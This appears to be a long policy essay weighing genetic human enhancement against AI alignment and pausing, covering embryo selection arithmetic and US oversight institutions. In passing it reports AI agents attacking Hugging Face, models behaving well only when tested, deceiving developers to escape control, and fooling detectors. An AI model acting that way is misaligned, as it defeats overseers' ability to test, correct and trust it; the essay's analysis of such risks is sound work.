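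Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists kept confusing believing they knew how to turn lead into gold with actually knowing, though the two should feel different. Chemistry could still develop because a failed experiment didn't kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers aligning a superintelligence would get no second attempt, so the work would require people who almost never expect an idea to work when it won't.

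The obvious alternative is to have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. But many people reject the first claim. If Dario Amodei is right that a year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger, there is no need to wait for a generation of enhanced humans.

The second premise is the most speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. But he also spent roughly his last 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. They could answer that this is why they want people more capable than Einstein. But no such people exist, so nobody knows whether they would be better at noticing their own mistakes or just better at defending them.

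Yudkowsky and Soares are "very uncertain" that the plan would work. They call it one option among several, and they welcome allies who want the shutdown without the enhancement. The case for a shutdown doesn't depend on enhancement, but a shutdown has no good end without some way of eventually solving alignment. Waiting for enhanced humans would also take a long time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, does not rely on enhancement, and a child born now would be only about 13 by then.

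### Would enhanced people be harder to align than AI?

Ordinary people couldn't check an enhanced researcher's alignment plan much better than they could check an AI's. They would have to trust the researcher, so the case for enhancing humans first depends heavily on the third premise.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it is false. In a November 2025 essay, he imagines an industrial program that creates millions of enhanced people a year, some with IQs of 300 or more. Everyone else would soon depend on them for science and economic growth, and would have to hope that they cared. We already know that people want power and status, that clever sociopaths can plan a coup, and that power tends to corrupt decent people.

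Millidge then compares the tools for dealing with this in AI and in humans. Developers choose an AI's training data and can read its reasoning without the AI detecting it. If they find a fault, they can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. They can also run many experiments in the time it takes to raise one child. Brain scans reveal very little, and the person being scanned knows about it. Nobody can restore an earlier version of a brain. Parents and schools control much less of what a child learns, and children often conclude the opposite of what adults tell them. Millidge argues that if people can't align AI with all these advantages, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

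Some of these advantages are shrinking. A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing, as Pachocki warned. Restoring an earlier version helps only if somebody notices the fault, and Millidge admits that a model might have fooled the detector.

The main answer to him is that people's values need less correcting than an AI's. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement* argues that similar minds tend to have similar values. Our idea of good values comes from the values people already have, so a slightly altered person raised in a slightly altered society will probably share most of them. An AI's values differ much more from ours at the start, even if its developers have better tools for changing them.

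Millidge replies that the values we want AI to have are mostly cultural, and that language models have already learned them from text. But having learned these values doesn't show that models care about them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had presumably learned that people disapprove of hacking.

Another disagreement is about how much enhanced people would vary. An AI developer needs to align only one model and can then copy it, whereas every enhanced person is different. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10 percent of a batch turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, and whether they would be executed or imprisoned for life. A commenter on the reply thought 10 percent was high and was not very worried, because the other enhanced people could deal with a few psychopaths.

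Suppose each enhanced researcher has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. A team of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of having a dangerous majority. Twenty copies of an AI model with the same risk would have a 10 percent chance of all being dangerous. The human team is therefore safer if the other members can stop a dangerous one, but riskier if one dangerous member is enough to cause a catastrophe.

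The calculation also assumes that the researchers' faults are independent. TsviBT worries that the first large group of enhanced people might become a close community whose members make the same mistakes. The commenter would reduce this risk by giving different genetic edits to each of about ten enhanced clones.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much smaller program than Millidge's. They would enhance intelligence slowly, in people who are already visibly altruistic, inside an institution with well-designed incentives, and they still think it reasonable to fear a power grab. Their plan is easier to defend than Millidge's, but the argument from similarity gets weaker as the gain in intelligence grows, and solving alignment needs the biggest gain. We are familiar with people who have 20 extra IQ points, but nobody has ever met anyone seven standard deviations above the mean, let alone the thirteen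 that an IQ of 300 would imply.

### Power, inequality and consent

A smarter population might build dangerous AI sooner, a risk that TsviBT, who supports enhancement, takes seriously. Research that depends on difficult new ideas would gain more from extra intelligence than regulation would, because regulation mostly takes time, legwork and persuasion. Alignment research might also gain less than capability research, because capability researchers can try many ideas in parallel and see which ones work, while many alignment problems will appear only in systems that don't exist yet.

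TsviBT still expects enhancement to reduce the risk, partly because of the reversal test, Bostrom and Toby Ord's method for exposing bias toward the status quo. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would. But anyone who thinks AI is the main danger can question the first premise, because a less intelligent humanity would take longer to build it. TsviBT also acknowledges that today's level has an advantage because institutions have adapted to it.

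Enhancement could start a race of its own. TsviBT suggests that a government might hurry to build AI if a rival were enhancing its citizens and refusing to share the method. Power would probably still spread more widely than with AI because, as argued in the reply to Millidge, enhanced people would grow up in different families and countries, and no company would own them. They would also need food and housing, so ordinary workers wouldn't have to compete with almost free copies of a genius. The reply goes too far in calling a future where the enhanced killed everyone else very bad but "still a human future", because the survivors being human wouldn't help the people they killed.

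In the discussion below the reply, one participant feared that society could split into a very intelligent caste and everyone else. Another expected a continuum, because the technology would spread gradually, parents would want different things, and currently usable genes account for only about 20 percent of the variation in intelligence. The second participant thought the price could eventually fall to between $5,000 and $25,000 per embryo and wanted governments to subsidize the procedure. Even the lower price is more than a year's income for much of the world's population, so without large subsidies the rich would benefit first.

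Subsidies risk coercion, because a government that pays for enhancement could also decide which traits to pay for. The same participant therefore wants general vouchers that parents can spend as they choose. This fits TsviBT's view of reprogenetics. *New cause area* (2026) defines it as technology for parents' own genetic choices. Vouchers wouldn't restrain an authoritarian state. TsviBT notes that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to do AI research.

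Parents can also misuse their choices, for example by selecting for obedience. Several people in these discussions are more comfortable with raising intelligence or preventing disease than with changing personality, which affects a child's values in ways nobody understands well. This is a problem for the alignment plan because Millidge expects people to select for kindness as well as IQ, and personality changes are the hardest to justify and to get right.

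An unborn child can't consent to being genetically enhanced. TsviBT admits the problem and replies that parents could also give the child genes for exceptional health and sanity. That might make the child more likely to approve later, but it isn't consent. A better reply is that nobody consents to their genes or upbringing, and that parents already make choices that shape a child's whole life. This reply works well for parents who want a healthy, clever child, but less well for what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", because those children would grow up knowing that adults had created them for a job on which everyone's survival might depend.

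Enhancing adults would avoid this, and it would let an institution choose people of known character. But TsviBT's optimistic estimate is that editing adult brains could add at most two or three standard deviations. Reaching seven would require starting with people four or five above the mean, and only about 1 person in 30,000 is even four above it. TsviBT also thinks restricting enhancement to good people would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught, which conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of choosing altruists.

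### Intelligence or wisdom

The most damaging objection may be that humanity isn't short of intelligence. A commenter on TsviBT's list of risks estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, but that almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. The commenter concluded that strategic judgment depends surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, enhancement would create harder problems without making people better at choosing which problems to work on.

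The estimate is probably too high, and later figures in the thread ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. A bigger flaw is that the inference considers only the very intelligent. Almost nobody with an average IQ works on AI risk either, so testing whether intelligence helps requires comparing the two groups' rates, and the rate among the very intelligent is presumably higher.

TsviBT has a better illustration of the worry. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would do little damage if he also gained an adult's self-control, but would be a disaster otherwise. TsviBT answers that wisdom and good judgment are difficult cognitive tasks, so more intelligence should help with them. It probably helps somewhat. TsviBT also wants to improve other traits, for example through good parenting, and the culture in which enhanced children would grow up.

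The dispute over AI's speed suggests that understanding the technology better isn't enough to slow it down. The people who signed the July letter from AI company employees understand it as well as anyone, yet they see no way for one company to slow down alone. Making both players in a prisoner's dilemma smarter doesn't change their payoffs. But smarter people might invent better ways to verify an agreement, which would change the incentives.

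Timing is a serious problem for this hope. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, countries have to stop AI before the enhanced researchers grow up, so unenhanced people would have to solve the hardest coordination problem. Enhanced people could help maintain a halt or end it safely, but they would arrive too late to start it. This objection applies less to TsviBT, who sees a substantial chance that superhuman AI is many decades away even without a halt, though recent AI progress makes that much harder to count on.

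### Aguirre's alternative: keep AI a tool

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants to empower people without changing them. The executive summary of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* lists eugenics, the bioengineering of humans, and space weapons among the things humanity has decided not to pursue. He wants to add smarter-than-human AI to that list and build "Tool AI" instead.

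Aguirre classifies AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three could replace people. He would prevent anyone from building such a system, mainly by capping the compute that companies can use to train and run AI. He would allow tools that are strong in one of the three properties, or in two if their makers take much greater care. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else.

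To control these tools as Aguirre describes in *Engineering the future*, people would make the important decisions. Where a system acted on its own, its developer would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that number. Ideally, the developer would prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre wrote, researchers could produce such proofs only for short programs, but he hoped AI would extend the method. AI has since become far better at proofs, though someone still has to specify exactly what to prove.

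This approach would serve two of the three purposes that supporters give for enhancement. People would keep their influence because AI would never overtake them, so they wouldn't have to catch up with it. They might also govern better, since AI could trace where information came from, mediate disputes and find agreements that benefit every side. Nobody would have to make choices on behalf of children or wait for them to grow up. Aguirre accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

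He also acknowledges that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that tools can still spread dangerous knowledge, displace workers and manipulate people. He thought institutions could probably manage these problems as long as AI stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. AI has since become more powerful, and agents that work for hours across many kinds of task are already strong in at least two of his properties. Adopting his plan now would mean withdrawing or restricting products that many people use, which is much harder than not building them in the first place.

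Tool AI leaves alignment unsolved. Aguirre thinks humanity might eventually choose to build something more powerful, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely, and he expects people with good tools to develop both. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that unenhanced people ever could. But they think AI specialized in biotechnology might speed up enhancement, so their plan also has a use for the kind of tools he proposes.

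## What human enhancement could deliver, and when

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* that they are not experts in the biotechnology their plan needs. That technology can so far do much less than they hope. Parents can already pay to choose among their embryos for predicted intelligence, which probably adds a few IQ points. Methods that might add far more depend on steps that nobody has completed in humans, and the most promising ones produce babies, who would have to grow up before they could work on alignment.

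### Choosing among embryos

During in-vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Before the transfer, a lab can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and compute a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. Ishii (2026) notes in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that parents can already buy such tests to find embryos deemed "intelligent".

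Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

i × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. If a score explains 10 percent, its predictions for the whole population have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points. Siblings differ less than strangers because only half of a population's genetic variance lies within families. Among one couple's embryos, the standard deviation is therefore 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The remaining term, i, is how many standard deviations above average the highest-scoring embryo is expected to be. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so the gain is about 5 points.

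| Embryos | i | r² = 0.05 | r² = 0.12 | r² = 0.33 | r² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 24.3 |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) also got 11.5 points for ten embryos when they simulated ten million couples in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points in the embryos' genetic potential, which is what the formula gives for r² = 0.50.

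Today's scores are much weaker than that. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) combined public data on intelligence and years of schooling into one score and tested it on British twins. It explained 12 percent of the variation in cognitive ability in early adulthood, and 15 percent of the variation in a common factor they extracted from tests at many ages. The older score for intelligence alone explains about 5 percent. Schooling is only a rough proxy for intelligence, but the schooling score explains up to 9 percent because it comes from a study of three million people.

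The makers of one commercial score report 16 percent, which would give about 6.6 points with ten embryos. They have not disclosed exactly how they built it, so outsiders can't check the figure.

### Why the scores are weaker within families

All these percentages come from comparing people in different families, but parents have to choose between siblings. The formula allows for siblings being genetically similar, but not for the score partly reflecting people's circumstances. Parents who carry variants associated with long schooling also tend to have more money and education, and their children do better partly for that reason. Siblings grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help predict which of them will be cleverer.

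*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019) found that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60 percent weaker within families than between them, probably mainly because of families' social and economic status. With a similar loss, Lin and Plomin's score would yield roughly 2 or 3 points instead of 5.7. The makers of the commercial score left out schooling data to avoid this problem. They report a loss of only about 12 percent, which would leave 5.8 points.

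In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues calculated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the polygenic scores available then. They also tested the approach on 28 real families, using height, which is much easier to predict than IQ. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only 7 of the families and was shorter than the family average in 5.

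Larger studies will improve the scores, but perhaps not by much. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, uses sibling data to estimate that even an ideal score of the usual kind would explain only 14 percent of the variation in IQ within families. With such a score, choosing among ten healthy embryos, an optimistic number for one couple, would gain at most about 6 points. That is less than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes between two tests a month apart.

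This ceiling may be too low. The short tests in large genetic studies measure ability imprecisely, which makes genes look less important than they are. If their reliability is 0.6, the 14 percent becomes about 23 percent of the variation in underlying ability, and the ceiling rises to about 8 points. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had earlier put the ceiling at 9 points, using estimates that common variants explain a third of the variation. Even 9 points is far below what solving alignment is supposed to require.

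*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* warns that selecting for one trait may change another, and that a score based on today's adults may predict less well for children who grow up in a different environment. Ishii suggests that policymakers consider prohibiting the practice, though they might eventually allow it for serious diseases that develop late in life.

Embryo selection would also do little to improve how well a country governs itself. Only a few percent of births in rich countries involve IVF. If 3 percent of children gained 5 IQ points each, the average would rise by 0.15 points. Parents using a polygenic score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ would need about 20 million embryos per child to gain 20 points, which is the low end of what might noticeably help.

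### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Selection would be much more powerful if it could run for many generations without anyone growing up in between. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described such a method in 2009. A lab would:

1. Make a batch of embryos and score them.
2. Take stem cells from the best ones.
3. Turn those stem cells into eggs and sperm.
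4. Combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make the next batch, and start again.

Only the last batch would produce a child. If each round added 5.7 points, a gain of 105 points (seven standard deviations) would take 19 rounds. With r² = 0.50, it would take about nine.

Real gains would probably shrink from round to round. Selection gradually uses up the variation it works on. Most scores also rely on genetic markers that merely lie near the variants that matter, and each reshuffling of DNA separates some markers from those variants. There is also no way to check whether the effects still add up this far outside the normal range.

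TsviBT prefers a variation that selects among cells in a dish instead of embryos. If scientists learn to make cells that halve their chromosomes, as eggs and sperm do, and then keep dividing, he estimates that selection could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for roughly $100,000. With a score that explains a little over a tenth of the variation in IQ, this would add about 50 points, half his goal of 105. If the score lost 60 percent of its predictive power within families, the gain would be about 20 points. Reaching 105 points with ten standard deviations of selection would require a score that explained half the variation.

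The main obstacle to repeated selection is making the eggs and sperm. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. The eggs produced healthy pups that lived normal lifespans and had pups of their own. Human cells have proved harder:

- *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions* (2025) describes getting human stem cells to begin meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes. Beginning it is still several steps from a working egg or sperm.
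- Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined human stem cells with mouse testis cells and transplanted them into mice. Some began the division that leads to sperm, but none matured, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*.
- In June 2026 the company Conception announced that it had made the first early human eggs from stem cells, starting with a blood sample. By its own account, in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), it still has to grow them to maturity.

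Some companies may be moving faster than the evidence supports. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) describes unsolved scientific and safety problems behind claims of lab-made human sperm.

TsviBT thinks the hardest part is giving the cells the right chemical marks. These marks control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of them. An embryo with excellent genes could still fail to develop if the pattern were wrong. Getting the marks right is harder for repeated selection than for fertility treatment, because the cells would have to go through many cycles without accumulating damage. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought that adding eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make the effects very large.

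### Editing embryos

Gene editing changes variants directly, so parents wouldn't have to rely on chance to get the right combination. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. The experiment caused international outrage and led to his imprisonment. It showed that edited embryos can become living children, but not that the procedure is safe.

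Resistance to HIV can depend on one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues write in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that a single variant usually changes a trait by less than about 1 percent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points for IQ. A gain of 15 points would take at least 100 edits of that size, and a gain of seven standard deviations would take at least 700. Scientists would also have to distinguish the variants that cause the effect from those that only lie near them.

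The risk of harm rises quickly with so many edits. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 37 percent chance of escaping it, and an embryo with 700 would have less than a 0.1 percent chance. A lab could avoid much of this risk by editing stem cells in stages, checking their DNA and discarding the failures. But it would then have to turn the remaining cells into eggs or sperm, which is also the main obstacle to repeated selection.

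Researchers can now alter dozens to hundreds of sites in the genome at once in laboratory cells, according to *From Gene Function to Precision Intervention* (2026). They do this to learn what genes do, often by spreading the changes over many cells, and not to produce one healthy cell with every change. Companies working on embryos have much more modest aims. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is using cells to test its technology for repairing disease genes. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, says that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Herasight benefits if customers choose screening over waiting for editing, but the technical evidence supports Anomaly's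 view.

### Drugs, gene therapy and implants for adults

Methods that work on adults would avoid the long wait, but they are the least developed, and much of the case for them is speculation.

Stimulants such as modafinil can help tired people stay alert, but they have only small effects on the test scores of healthy, rested adults. TsviBT calls cognition-enhancing drugs "weaksauce" and explains why with what he calls Algernon's law: if a simple change made brains smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. There are ways around this law. For example, evolution had to save energy, but people with plenty of food can support a brain that uses more. A drug might also restore the ability to learn that adults had as children, but TsviBT hasn't studied this idea enough to know whether it makes sense, and the adult brain may have permanently lost the necessary connections.

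In 2024 the US approved a gene therapy for a rare inherited disorder that surgeons deliver directly into the brain. It adds a working copy of a single gene to cells in one small region. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of edits in billions of cells. Many cells would receive none of the edits, the editing tools can damage DNA, and some of the genes act only in childhood. TsviBT's optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations already allows for some of these problems, but no experiment in people supports a figure close to that.

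Brain implants let some people with paralysis move a cursor or type by thinking. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. TsviBT says current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections and thinks they would probably need more than a million to have a large effect on problem-solving. Electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so adding more of them would do a lot of damage.

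Even with better electrodes, no one would know what a computer should send to a brain to help it think. TsviBT is therefore more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, since neurons can already use signals from other neurons. An implant might link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, which could soon be feasible, but it isn't clear that the linked pair would solve hard problems much better than two people talking. Surgeons might also transplant lab-grown neurons. Human brain tissue can integrate into the brains of mice, but no one knows whether more neurons would make a person smarter.

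### Brain emulation

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working simulation of it on a computer. Programmers could then speed up the simulation, copy it and test improvements on the copies. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

Simulating a brain takes more than a wiring map. TsviBT writes that scientists understand some of what happens in a neuron within a second, but little about the slower processes that thinking also needs, which last more than about five seconds. He also worries about the emulation's values. The older structures deep in the brain, which have a lot to do with what people want, are more varied than the cortex and therefore harder to model. If engineers filled the gaps with whatever seemed to work, they might produce an intelligent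 mind that no longer cared about the same things as the person they had scanned.

Emulation also fits badly with a pause in AI development. Even partial success could be a major advance in AI. A finished emulation, like any AI model, could run faster than a human and copy itself. A government that had halted AI because of these abilities would have good reason to halt emulation too.

### The two calendars

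A child conceived early in 2027 will turn 20 late in 2047 and could start a research career in 2054, after finishing a doctorate at 27. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI better than the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, the year the child is born. Under their plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, the child would be about 12 when the delay ended.

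That child could benefit only from choosing among a few embryos. Anything stronger would take additional time to develop. If it takes 15 to 30 years to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, select or edit over many rounds, and test the result for safety, the first strongly enhanced children would be born between 2042 and 2057 and turn 20 between 2062 and 2077.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | No pause | Pause to 2040 | Pause of several decades |
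|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | About 2 to 9 | Too late | Too late | Small effect, from 2047 |
| Repeated selection or many edits | 20 to 50 with current scores, perhaps over 100 with much better ones | Too late | Too late | Adults from the 2060s or 2070s |
| Gene editing in adults | At most 30 to 45 | Too late | Only after several breakthroughs | Possible |
| Drugs | A few at most | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect |
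| Brain implants | Unknown | Too late | Unlikely | Possible |
| Brain emulation | Unknown | Too late | Unlikely, and a form of AI | Possible, but a form of AI |

Without a pause, enhancement can affect the outcome only if AI takes decades longer than the forecasters expect. A pause to 2040 would leave 13 years for methods that work on adults, but planning a pause around them would be unwise. In those years researchers would have to invent a treatment, test it on animals and then try it on healthy volunteers, who have no disease to justify the risk. The people who received it would also need time to do the research.

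If AI development paused for several decades, repeated embryo selection and large-scale gene editing would have the best chance of producing the enhanced people Yudkowsky and Soares want to work on alignment. The pause would need to last roughly 35 to 50 years for the first of them to reach age 20, and longer for them to solve alignment. A single round of embryo selection is available much sooner, but its effect is too small to justify a pause.

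### Whether AI could speed up the biology

AI could speed up the research, but enhanced children would still take 20 years to grow up. If AI made 15 to 30 years of research ten times as fast, the research would take 1.5 to 3 years. The total would fall from 35–50 years to 21.5–23 years, and the first strongly enhanced people would turn 20 around 2049. A further tenfold speedup would save less than three more years.

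Even the first tenfold speedup is probably too optimistic. Conception already uses deep-learning models to compare its cells with a large dataset on human ovaries, which can show sooner whether an experiment is going wrong. But the cells still take time to develop, and researchers have to wait for animals, and eventually children, to grow up before they know whether a lab-made egg leads to a healthy adult.

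Adult treatments would benefit more from faster research because they don't have to wait for a child to grow up. But general AI that could do 30 years of biology in three could probably do much AI research too, and a pause is meant to prevent such a system from being built. A pause could still allow narrower tools, such as those that predict what a genetic variant does or design a more accurate gene editor. These tools might make repeated selection or adult editing possible some years earlier, but not early enough for a child conceived with their help to be an adult by 2040.

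## What institutions pacing needs within one country

A halt that lasted until enhanced children grew up would need a government able to enforce it for decades. Even Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days needs someone to notice that a company has a new model, check how the company uses it, and act if it cheats. Lifland and colleagues put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation in their long-term plan, but they think it may be good in practice to regulate domestically first.

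Pacing AI within one country would require institutions to do five jobs: measure how much AI is speeding up research, find out about incidents, judge how dangerous a project is, order a halt, and protect companies that agree to slow down together. In the United States, outsiders who measure the speedup or judge a project's danger mostly do so by invitation. The government can delay a release informally, and companies that agreed to slow down together would be taking a legal risk.

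### Measuring the speed of research

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which shows that an outside group can measure how fast a company is improving its models. But Anthropic volunteered, and METR has no right to make the same measurement at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The obvious public body for pacing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and that a House draft from June would establish it in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a later secretary could presumably close it.

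Some rules need much better measurements than others. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times the old pace, regulators couldn't tell from METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic whether the company was obeying the law or going almost twice as fast as allowed. A cap on compute is easier to check, because auditors can at least count chips and hours.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company all the time and can observe a model as it is developed, while an ordinary auditor sees the documents a company hands over, often about a finished model. Amodei gives embedded evaluators three tasks: checking that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess alignment. The last task covers the training process as well as the finished model, which matters because a model may have learned to behave well only when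 somebody is testing it.

METR started its work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei made his commitment. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps to the whole industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. External auditors don't have to be embedded, so a company could meet the deadline while giving them much less access than Amodei describes.

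Anthropic has changed its position on who should choose and pay evaluators. In June it wanted companies to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, and it proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By October it was circulating a draft bill that would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). That condition is weak because a company could pay in full for a harsh report and then hire a different evaluator the next year.

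Evaluators also need to be able to report what they find. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors was a fair reason to redact METR's public report, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a private verifier could see a company's unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan.

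Amodei's precedent is banking, where US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners have a legal right to the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Amodei's evaluators would also work on site, but they would lack these powers unless a law granted them, which is why he wants governments to require other companies to follow Anthropic. In September, Senator Adam Schiff of California also called for a legal requirement in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

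Supervisors who have legal powers may still not use them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate how its supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred to the banks and that many staff were afraid to speak up. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so outsiders learn about poor supervision only after a bank gets into trouble. Outsiders can more easily check the work of AI evaluators who publish their findings, as METR did, even with the redactions.

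### Finding out about incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How much a regulator learns from the reports depends on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with the June House draft. The state definitions can require actual harm, such as an injury or loss of property, which the federal draft did not require. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which the state laws include.

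The July bill covers both. It counts loss of control whether or not anyone gets hurt, and deception that happens outside a planned test and shows that the risk has risen. This is better for pacing because a rule that requires harm could miss warnings like the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage.

Reporting deadlines matter too. Anthropic's June framework gives companies 15 days to report a serious security incident. Under that rule, the government could have learned of the six-day attack on Hugging Face more than a week after it ended. A report that late can still help improve the rules, but it can't help anyone stop the agents.

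The definition can't be too broad either. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to report every one of the tens of thousands of cases they were investigating in September, the serious ones would be hard to find.

### Safety cases and mandatory tests

Britain's offshore oil industry shows how safety cases work as an institution. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Running an installation is prohibited by default, and the operator has the burden of proving its case to the regulator before it can start.

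OpenAI has adopted part of this. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it wrote that it now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review is valuable for pacing because a model can speed up research inside the company long before customers see it. But OpenAI can change these requirements, since they are company policy.

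A regulator would also have a harder job than the one in Britain. Engineers understand how fires spread on a platform, but, as Westover objected, nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. For now, an honest regulator would have to refuse many models or admit to approving them on weak evidence.

The standard of approval matters as much as the evidence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier would ask whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The answer depends on how large the verifier expects the benefits to be. Somebody who accepted Nick Bostrom's simplest model, with its 97 percent threshold, could approve almost anything. A fixed ceiling on risk, like the one Lifland and colleagues suggested, avoids this problem.

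The federal government does not yet require testing. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call.

### Ordering a halt

Stopping an AI system requires a technical means and someone with the authority to use it. OpenAI's central system for halting jobs within 35 seconds provides the technical means. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This helps when a company wants to stop agents that have gotten out of hand, but it doesn't restrain a company that wants to keep going.

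The government has already held back one release without any formal power to do so. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress quotes Altman calling this "bad news". OpenAI released the model more widely after the administration approved it in July. Informal power lets the government act quickly, but outsiders don't know what standard the officials applied, and the request didn't stop OpenAI from using the model internally.

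The July FRONTIER Act would go further. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or do a billion dollars of damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so a suspension could last about four and a half months before it had to be renewed. Renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

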